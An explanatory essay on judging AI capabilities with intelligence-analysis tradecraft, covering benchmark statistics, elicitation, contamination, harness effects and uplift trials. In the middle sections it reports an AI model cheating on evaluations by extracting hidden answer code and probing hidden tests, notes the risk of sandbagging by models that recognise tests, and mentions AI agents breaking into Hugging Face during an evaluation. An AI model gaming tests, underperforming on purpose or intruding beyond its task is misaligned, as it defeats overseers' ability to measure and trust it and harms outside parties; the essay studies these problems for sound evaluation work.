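# How Institutions Can Judge What an AI System Is Able to Do: Analytic Tradecraft for AI Capability Assessment and Forecasting

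## What does it mean to assess an AI system as an analyst would?

Analytic tradecraft is the set of working rules intelligence analysts use to reach and report judgements when their sources are incomplete and often have an interest in the answer. The rules cover, for example, how to describe a source and what to do with a rival explanation. In 2022 Girish Sastry, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting at OpenAI, suggested that somebody should develop an equivalent for artificial intelligence. He made the suggestion in a one-paragraph proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A center applying epistemic best practices to predicting & evaluating AI progress*. Sastry observed that many separate organisations and individuals already evaluate and forecast AI progress, but that not all of them have what the work needs. He named technical expertise, skill in "epistemic best practices" (roughly,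 habits of reasoning that make a judgement more likely to be right) and institutional legitimacy, the standing that leads others to accept a body's verdicts.

Sastry's centre would write bottom-line reports answering the question "How capable is AI system X?". It would offer AI groups forecasts, or training in the methods of superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate probability forecasts. It would host adversarial collaborations, joint projects in which people who disagree agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Its staff would also point out flaws in academic evaluations of AI. More generally, the centre would pioneer "analytic tradecraft" for AI progress, though Sastry did not specify what that tradecraft would consist of.

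### Capability and performance

Analysts need to define "capable" before they can report on whether an AI system is. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion and under particular constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a false-belief test (which checks whether she understands that other people can believe untrue things) because she does not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible completions may show that it has the relevant competence. A single success or failure therefore does not prove whether a system has a capacity.

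Under the definition in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024), a model can do X if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". In practice, "tried" means that somebody has set the system up properly and directed it to the task. The definition leaves open whether a model has anything like intentions.

*Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, identifies three features of this definition: reliability, the gap between competence and performance, and what Harding and Sharadin call non-coincidence. Suppose a system fixes a software bug. Reliability means that it would also fix most other bugs of the same kind. The gap between competence and performance matters if the system fails, because the testers may have given it no way to run the program and see the error. Non-coincidence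 rules out success for the wrong reason, such as reproducing the fixed program from memory because it was in the training data.

The phrase "under appropriate conditions" means that a claim about capability is incomplete unless it specifies the system's set-up. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, want evaluators to record the system's identity (its version and whether anyone has fine-tuned it) and its operational context (its settings, tools and computing budget). Two systems with identical parameters may differ in what they can do if only one of them can run its own code.

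Capability also differs from propensity, which is a system's tendency to behave in a certain way. For example, a system could be able to break into a computer network without being inclined to do so. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, and more of it consistently leads to better results. With a propensity, too much can do as much harm as too little.

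### Evaluation, assessment and forecast

People who ask how good an AI system is may want to know what it did in a test, what it can do, or what later systems will do. An evaluation is a test or set of tests that records what a system did. It might show, for example, that the system solved 31 of 50 programming tasks with certain tools and a certain budget. A capability assessment is a reasoned judgement of what the system can do, based on that result and all the other available evidence. A forecast is about systems that nobody has built yet.

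The step from evaluation to assessment is easy to miss. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that developers and researchers often present benchmark results (scores on a standard set of test questions) as direct measurements of capability, when they are inferences. Treating a score as evidence of capability assumes some theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

Treverton and Gabbard (2008), in RAND's *Assessing the Tradecraft of Intelligence Analysis*, distinguish puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has a definite answer that the right information would reveal, such as whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A mystery is about something future and contingent, and no information could settle it. Assessing what a current AI system can do is much closer to solving a puzzle, although nobody can try every possible set-up. Forecasting what systems will do two years from now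 means dealing with a mystery, and tests of current systems give only limited help with that. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, a funder's call for research, describes current capability evaluations as "more like snapshots than predictive tools".

Forecasters still need a snapshot of current capability. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, relies heavily on time horizons estimated by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecasters estimate how fast the horizon doubles and how long it must become before a system counts as an automated coder. In a 2026 update, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut his median estimate of the required horizon, at 80 per cent success, from three years to one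 year because a model that already existed, Opus 4.6, had impressed him so much.

If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, a target one third as long arrives log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings sooner. With the doubling time of 4.5 months that Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland adopted, that is about seven months. An opinion about a present system can thus move a forecast by more than half a year even if the trend doesn't change. Similarly, an assessor who underrates today's horizon by a factor of two forecasts every later milestone one doubling time too late.

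### Where the tradecraft came from

Sherman Kent, more than anyone, made intelligence analysis a profession in the United States. As a historian at Yale, he taught undergraduates to test the authenticity of their sources and then to curb their own prejudices, and he took those habits into wartime intelligence in 1941. Davis (1992), in *Analysis and Policy*, calls Kent's *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) probably the most influential book on American intelligence analysis. Kent joined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1950 and ran its Office of National Estimates from 1952 until he retired in 1967.

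Much of Sherman Kent's doctrine, as Davis (2002) describes it in *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*, also applies to assessing AI systems. Analysts should make their working assumptions explicit and then challenge them. They should be wary when a whole team agrees at once. Kent preferred to express likelihood in odds rather than adjectives, and when a deputy complained that he was turning the office into a bookmaker's, he replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet. He did not promise that the method would always work. In 1962 he and his analysts failed to anticipate that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kent remained convinced that they had applied the standards diligently and still reached the wrong answer.

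Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* is about how analysts can compensate for the limits of their own minds when information is ambiguous and circumstances keep changing. In his introduction to the book, Davis sums up its message as a demand that analysts be self-conscious about how they reason.

These were professional habits until two failures put intelligence analysis under public scrutiny. Inquiries into the first, the attacks of 11 September 2001, looked mainly at relations between the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, but Treverton and Gabbard hold that analysis was central to that failure too. It was plainly central to the second, the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The commission that investigated the Iraq failure found analysts "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions", and a Senate committee blamed poor tradecraft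 for errors in the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished analysis met proper standards of tradecraft. According to ODNI, the standards date from 2007, and the director approved a revised version in January 2015.

### The nine standards of ICD 203

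Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, independent of political consideration, timely and based on all available sources. It also requires analysis to meet nine tradecraft standards. ICD 203 does not address AI, but the nine standards can be applied to AI assessment with little adjustment.

1. Describe how good the sources, data and methods are. Among the things that can weaken a source, the directive lists its age, its motivation, possible bias, and "denial and deception". An AI assessor would report who ran each test, on which version and with how much access to the model, and would label a self-reported result, one published by the system's own developer, as just that.

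2. State the uncertainty and explain its causes. Analysts give a likelihood, in words that ICD 203 ties to fixed ranges of probability, and keep it apart from their confidence in the evidence. An assessor who writes that a system can "probably" do something owes the reader the reason for the "probably". Perhaps the testers ran only a dozen tasks, or had the model for two days.

3. Keep information, assumptions and judgements apart. That a system solved 31 of 50 tasks is information. That none of the tasks was in its training data is often an assumption. That it would do as well on a company's own software is a judgement, and the assessor should say what becomes of it if the assumption turns out to be false.

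4. Analyse the alternatives. A high score may come from skill, but also from memorised answers or lax marking. A low score may mean that the system lacks the skill or that the testers gave it the wrong tools. The assessor should set out the plausible explanations and name the findings that would favour one over another.

5. Be relevant to the reader. A ministry deciding whether to restrict a model and a hospital deciding whether to buy it need to know different things about it. An average over a thousand exam questions may help neither.

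6. Argue clearly, with the main message first. An assessment would open with a sentence on what the system can do and put the score tables after it. The tests on which the system did badly belong in the argument as well.

7. Explain what has changed since the last judgement. This is harder for AI than it sounds. A score can rise because the model is better, because the testers improved the harness (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated steps) or because they changed the test, and readers need to know which. If two teams of assessors disagree, they should tell their readers so.

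8. Be accurate, and do not duck hard questions to lower the risk of being wrong. Judgements should be clear enough for others to check later. "The system may assist with cyberattacks" fails on this count, since no outcome could refute it. Kent made the same complaint about "may" and "could", which he took to cover any odds above zero and below 100 per cent.

9. Use visual material where it helps. This is the slightest of the nine, though a chart of success rates against length of task tells a reader more than one overall percentage.

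### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

AI assessors, like intelligence analysts, have to deal with sources that have a stake in their conclusions. Much of the evidence about a new system comes from the company that sells it, and Carro and colleagues warn that without well-designed evaluations, governments risk relying on incomplete, misleading or selectively reported information. A developer can withhold details of how it ran a test, and a system might conceivably perform below its ability during one. Outsiders often have difficulty detecting either problem. In *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the funder Coefficient Giving describes significant limits on third-party evaluators' access and expects tighter security to restrict it further.

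The readers are also alike. Kent wanted assessments timed to the decisions of the officials who would use them. A regulator with a release date approaching is in much the same position, because even a perfect answer is of little use after the release.

Anyone with access to a model can run it many times under varied conditions and count the results. This is a large advantage over an intelligence analyst in 2002, who could not do the same with Iraq. When a score has two plausible explanations, an AI assessor can often design a test to tell them apart, whereas an intelligence analyst choosing between explanations may have to wait for new information.

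Repetition does not remove every error, though. Jo and Wilson start from classical test theory, in which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus a random error ε:

φ = θ + ε

If ε averages zero, enough repeated tests will bring the mean close to θ. For AI systems they propose something more like this, for each question i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s is the shift due to the wording of the question, r the shift due to settings such as the randomness of the output, and g the shift due to context, such as the instructions a model receives beforehand. A tester who repeats one question a thousand times, in the same words and under the same settings, averages away the random noise, ε, but not these three shifts. To learn about them, the tester has to vary the wording, the settings and the context.

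The analogy also fails because AI systems change faster than Soviet strategic programmes did. Kent's office estimated those programmes every year, and he made his analysts criticise the last estimate before they began the next. Developers replace AI models within months, so an assessor who reviews old judgements once a year may be reviewing judgements about a system that few people still use. In the same 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that agentic coding, in which a system works through many programming steps on its own, had advanced faster over the previous three to five months than its forecasters expected.

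## Why does a test score not settle what a system can do?

Suppose a system solves 31 of 50 programming tasks, a score of 62 per cent. Some of that score is luck, because another 50 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. If the tasks are a random sample, the standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 50) ≈ 0.069

or about 7 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the system's success rate on all such tasks could plausibly be anything from 49 to 75 per cent. A rival that solves 37 out of another 50 looks clearly better, but two equally good systems would differ by that much about one time in five. An assessor who wanted to know the rate to within 3 points would need about 1,000 tasks. Few developers of tests do this arithmetic. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language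 models and found that only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The formula also understates the uncertainty, since nobody draws test items at random from all the tasks a system might meet. In January, METR (2026) revised the pool of software tasks behind its time horizons but kept many of the old tasks. The models had not changed, yet the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 per cent, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their spread of difficulty.

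A larger test reduces sampling error, but it does nothing about a fault that pushes every score in the same direction.

### Scores that are too low

Elicitation is the work of getting a system's best performance out of it, and much of it depends on how many tokens (short pieces of text) the system may use. Most tests limit how many a model may read and write on each task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, reports how scores changed as researchers raised that limit step by step. About 8 per cent of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks required budgets of at least 10 million tokens to solve. For the best current models, the time horizon at 80 per cent success was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

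Longer tasks use more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Limits also distort trends, because newer models make better use of large numbers of tokens. In February 2026, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, it now finds a trend about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

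An assessor can detect this problem by raising the budget until the score stops rising. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model levelled off within its usual budget. If the score is still rising when the testers stop, it is only a lower bound. Further gains can take increasing amounts of computing. AISI found on its cyber tasks that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. A flat curve is also inconclusive. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that it may mean that extra computing does not help, or that the rules of the test leave the model no way to use it.

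The number of attempts also matters. A system that succeeds at a task one time in twenty has about a 60 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row. Someone who can make 100 attempts, and can tell when one has worked, will almost certainly succeed at least once. A one-in-twenty success rate does not meet Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability, which requires reliable success, but it may be enough for an attacker who only has to get in once. Measured ability can also depend heavily on the success rate required. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

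Prompts can lower a score too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested models without worked examples and compared its rankings with those in HELM, a large benchmark study that shows models a few examples before each question. The rankings agreed well on ten benchmarks, with a mean correlation of 0.74. The correlation was 0.25 on four others, where models write a free answer and a program accepts only an exact match, probably because models with no example to copy gave their answers in the wrong form. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so these correlations are rough. Reading a sample of the failed answers will usually reveal this kind of formatting error.

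A model may also refuse a task it could do. If it refuses 20 of 50 tasks and solves 24 of the other 30, it scores 48 per cent, although it solved 80 per cent of what it tried. Neither figure measures how it would have done on the 20 it refused. Models may refuse harmless tasks too, and Desai and colleagues found that those which refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. Testers can count refusals separately from failures and ask the developer for a version that refuses less. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

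Sometimes a score is misleading because the test marks correct answers wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model gets a bug description and the code from before the bug was repaired, and it passes if its own repair satisfies a set of hidden tests. Programmers wrote those tests to check one particular repair, so the tests can reject a different repair that works just as well.

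OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required details that the problem description did not mention. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, so a model fails if it fixes the bug without creating a function of that name. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered features that the description left out.

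About 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. A perfect programmer who could not guess the hidden requirements might therefore score no more than about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent and had been rising slowly, and the slowdown may have been due as much to the test as to the models. OpenAI did not audit the problems that o3 solved reliably, so the 59.4 per cent figure does not apply to the full benchmark.

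OpenAI advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the 731 public tasks. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of them (27.4 per cent) to be broken, and software engineers, in a separate review, judged 249 (34.1 per cent) to be broken. Some of the faults raise scores. For 9.4 per cent of the tasks, the fault the engineers named most often was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. The best models had scored 80.3 per cent, although only 73 per cent of the tasks were sound according to the first review and 66 per cent according to the second. At least about 8 points of that score must therefore have come from broken tasks, or at least 14 by the engineers' count. Lax tests, lucky guesses and memory could all have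 contributed.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had similar trouble with FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that 42 per cent of the problems had errors, and that Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12. Scores rose and the ranking of models stayed much the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news digest that relays Epoch's posts. If so, the errors distorted estimates of what each model could do more than they distorted comparisons between models.

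### Scores that are too high

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is particularly vulnerable because its problems come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning stated that Django, the software in question, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on the 500-problem benchmark, slightly more than the 6 points by which the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent.

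To see how far the contamination went, OpenAI had GPT-5 probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem over 15 turns, varying its approach. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of it, for some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only its identification number. Such probing can prove that a model has seen a problem, but it does not measure how much that raised the model's score. A model may also have learned something from an answer it cannot recite.

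A held-out test, whose questions stay private, gives better protection. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, asks benchmark designers to keep a representative set of questions private and measure how much worse models do on it than on the public questions. However, privacy can be incomplete. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems.

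Developers can also inflate a score without training on any test questions. Once a benchmark becomes popular, they try many techniques on it and keep those that raise the score, so they end up with techniques that suit that benchmark in particular. New questions of the same kind help expose this. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse when researchers gave them a new set. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause, although tuning to the test would produce the same drop. METR's revised task pool showed no sign of either, since recent models, which developers would have had the most opportunity to tune, did better on it. This is weak evidence against contamination and tuning because so many of the old tasks remained in the pool.

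A newer problem is that models can cheat during the test. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

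METR estimates a time horizon from a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. It calculated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, at 50 per cent success, in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

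METR's usual rule counts an attempt as a failure if the model took a shortcut, which underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes gives the model credit for programming it never did. Leaving them out avoids both errors but removes all the data on several long tasks, which are the most useful for measuring a strong model. The resulting interval for the length of task the model can complete runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

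METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's skills in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A better measurement would require reading the records of the runs, closing the loopholes and repeating the tasks. Varying the instructions would also help, since METR believes that their exact wording affects how often a model cheats.

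### When the score depends on the harness

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for one model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the text in front of the model.

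Such features can make a large difference in a long task. The model produces more text than fits in its context window, so the harness has to discard some of it. If the harness discards the wrong part, the model loses what it had already worked out.

The foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure for comparing Astra with other models, which is reasonable because all of them face the same conditions. But a claim about what Astra can do assumes a proper set-up, so 99.9 per cent is better evidence for that claim. The higher figure applies only to users who will have the same features, and only if the harness is not doing some of the problem-solving itself. The safest claim is about the model and the harness together.

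Less obvious settings can also affect a score. In Epoch AI's set-up for FrontierMath, a model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and no piece of code may run for more than 30 seconds. A model that finds a correct method that takes a minute to run has to look for another. Harnesses also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026, so one model's January score is not directly comparable with another's March score.

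An outside tester can catch a poor harness by first trying to reproduce the developer's published score. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, did this before relying on its own set-up for SWE-bench Pro, using OpenAI's coding agent to reproduce OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). A match suggests that the tester's software works properly, but the developer's set-up may not be the best possible either.

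### Tests that run out of range

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To place a horizon at 30 hours, a tester needs a good number of tasks around that length, and the model has to fail a fair share of them. Without those failures, the tester has to extend a curve past the data, and one or two results can move the estimate by many hours. The Decoder had earlier reported an upper limit of over 20 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR attributed to limited data.

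AISI's narrow cyber tasks have the same problem. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 scored close to 100 per cent on them. Two models that both score 99 per cent may differ greatly on harder work, and the test cannot measure that difference. Desai and colleagues screened for this problem by measuring the gap between the best model and the middle-ranked model on each benchmark, and they dropped four of their 56 benchmarks because the gap was too small. Until harder tasks exist, evaluators can honestly report such a score only as a lower bound on a model's ability.

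An imprecise result can still be useful if every plausible value leads to the same decision. METR put the horizon of an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, between 75 and 350 minutes. The interval is wide, but even its upper end is under six hours, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval under METR's usual rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, and much of it is beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

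### Construct validity

A test can be scored accurately and still not measure the ability it is named for. The degree to which it does measure that ability is called construct validity. For Open Philanthropy, this means in practice that high scores should go with good real-world performance, and low scores with poor performance. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME result is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

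For the review, 29 experts read papers that introduced new benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most papers (78.2 per cent) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but researchers dispute nearly half of those definitions. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, though a benchmark can be valid without such evidence. Some of these classifications are debatable, because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which may be better or worse.

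Desai and colleagues used the scores of 53 models to check whether reasoning tests measure reasoning. If they do, they should rank models in a similar order to one another and agree less with knowledge tests. But the reasoning tests' rankings agreed with those of knowledge tests about as well as they agreed with one another. The researchers also used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates ability and difficulty together, and found that a single ability predicted answers to both kinds of question about as well as two separate ones. In a subset of the benchmarks, sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement better than sharing a subject.

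The researchers also examined BBQ, a test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may reason badly, and accuracy on BBQ did correlate more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

Given these results, an assessor who sees a high score under the heading "reasoning" should look at the questions before reporting that the model reasons well. The results do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in a language model. Some models are better than others at nearly everything, which would make all the rankings look alike, and Desai and colleagues did not correct for that. A high score on biology questions also does not establish that the model would help a novice in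 a laboratory. That takes an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people working with and without the system.

### From "failed" to "cannot"

Passing a test is usually stronger evidence about a system's ability than failing it. A system that can do the task may still fail because of a small budget, a bad prompt, a refusal or a faulty answer key. If the items are fair and the system hasn't memorized the answers or cheated, it has few ways to pass without doing the task.

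Some invented figures show by how much. Suppose a system with the capability passes a certain test 70 per cent of the time, because the set-up sometimes lets it down, and a system without it passes 5 per cent of the time, by luck or lax marking. An assessor begins with no idea which kind of system this is, and so gives each possibility a probability of 50 per cent. After a pass, the probability that the system has the capability is

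0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 93 per cent.

After a failure it is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.95) = 24 per cent.

A pass is nearly conclusive, but a failure still leaves about a one in four chance that the system can do the task. Contamination makes a pass weaker evidence. If the answers are on the internet and a system that cannot do the task passes 40 per cent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is capable to only 64 per cent.

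Further failures lower the probability that the system is capable only if they have different causes. If a capable system would have failed three times for unrelated reasons, the probability falls from 24 per cent to about 3 per cent. If the same token limit would have made a capable system fail all three times, the probability stays at 24 per cent.

A score is harder to interpret when the system can recognise a test. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. That does not mean the model did worse than it could. But if a system recognises tests and has acquired a tendency to underperform in them, which researchers call sandbagging, testers may learn nothing about its capability from its failures. Changing the budget or the wording may not help, because the tendency could persist. One possible remedy is to train the model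 further on examples of success. If a little training raises its score sharply, it probably had most of the skill already. Open Philanthropy lists as open questions whether such training works reliably and how easily a developer could hide a capability from testers by training a model to fail.

An assessor can fairly conclude that a system cannot do a task when they have ruled out the other explanations for its failure one at a time. A person or another system should have solved the same items in the same environment, which shows that the items work. The score should have stopped rising as the testers increased the budget and the number of tries. A version of the model without refusals should also have failed, as should the model in a harness built by people trying hard to make it succeed. In the run records, the system should have misunderstood the problem rather than run out of tokens halfway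 through a sensible plan. Even 50 failures in 50 independent tries are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

If a dangerous task has a step that nobody can avoid, and the system fails at that step even with ample help, the assessor does not have to test the other steps. But passing a test of one necessary step does not show that the system can carry out the whole task, so Open Philanthropy wants harder tests, in which strong performance would be compelling evidence of a serious risk.

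A finding that a system cannot do a task also applies only to the tools and techniques that existed when testers evaluated it. A better harness can appear months later and improve the model's performance without any retraining.

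## What other evidence is there, and how should it be weighed?

A model may correctly explain how to do a task without enabling a beginner to do it. An uplift trial can test whether beginners do better with the model's help, and its result is most convincing if access to the AI system is assigned at random. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory.

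The study recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked alone on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-six could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

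The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent).

This does not show that the models were useless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the tasks were much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI greatly lowering the success rate or greatly raising it.

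The other results lean towards a small benefit. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

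A null result like this goes out of date faster than a positive one. If the models of mid-2025 had clearly helped novices, stronger models would probably help them too. The lack of a clear effect applies to newer models only if whatever held novices back is still there. In the chat logs from the DNA task, models often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents, an obstacle that a better model would remove. Lack of manual skill may be a more lasting obstacle, since both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

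Trials also become harder to run as AI becomes more useful. When METR (2026) measured how much AI tools speed up software developers, a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These are probably the people AI helps most, so the remaining sample understates the speed-up. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025.

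### What happens in use

Records of ordinary use cover far more tasks than a trial can. Anthropic finds that its model Claude succeeds at most of the tasks users give it, but less often on tasks that would take a person longer. METR's time-horizon tests show the same pattern. However, METR (2026) cautions that usage data usually suffer from selection effects, because users decide what to ask. A model's success rate rises without any change in the model if users stop giving it the tasks it fails at, and may fall as the model improves if they come to trust it with harder work.

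Incidents can reveal abilities that nobody thought to test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR published an investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated. One such event proves that agents can carry out this kind of attack, but it does not establish how often they would succeed or whether any of them could have done it alone. It is evidence of both propensity and capability, and an assessor has to separate the two.

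The absence of incidents is weaker evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) cited the lack of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research as one reason to think that the model could not. This argument works only if someone would have noticed the automation and reported it publicly, and a company that had automated part of its own research might well not disclose it.

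Experts can often find out why a system succeeded or failed by reading transcripts, as the chat logs of the biology trial show, but there are too many transcripts for people to read. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an automated system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 cases reach a human. That may be a sensible way to look for danger, but those 50 are the worst cases a program could find, so they are a poor basis for estimating what the agents usually do.

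### What developers measure and what their staff believe

Developers have measurements that outsiders cannot make. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed that the company had for years tracked how well each model predicts the next piece of text in a private dataset. On a logarithmic scale, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models have gone below 0.8. The measure covers only pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. OpenAI also accepts that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

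Counts of output need even more interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. The inference depends on a line of code being as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

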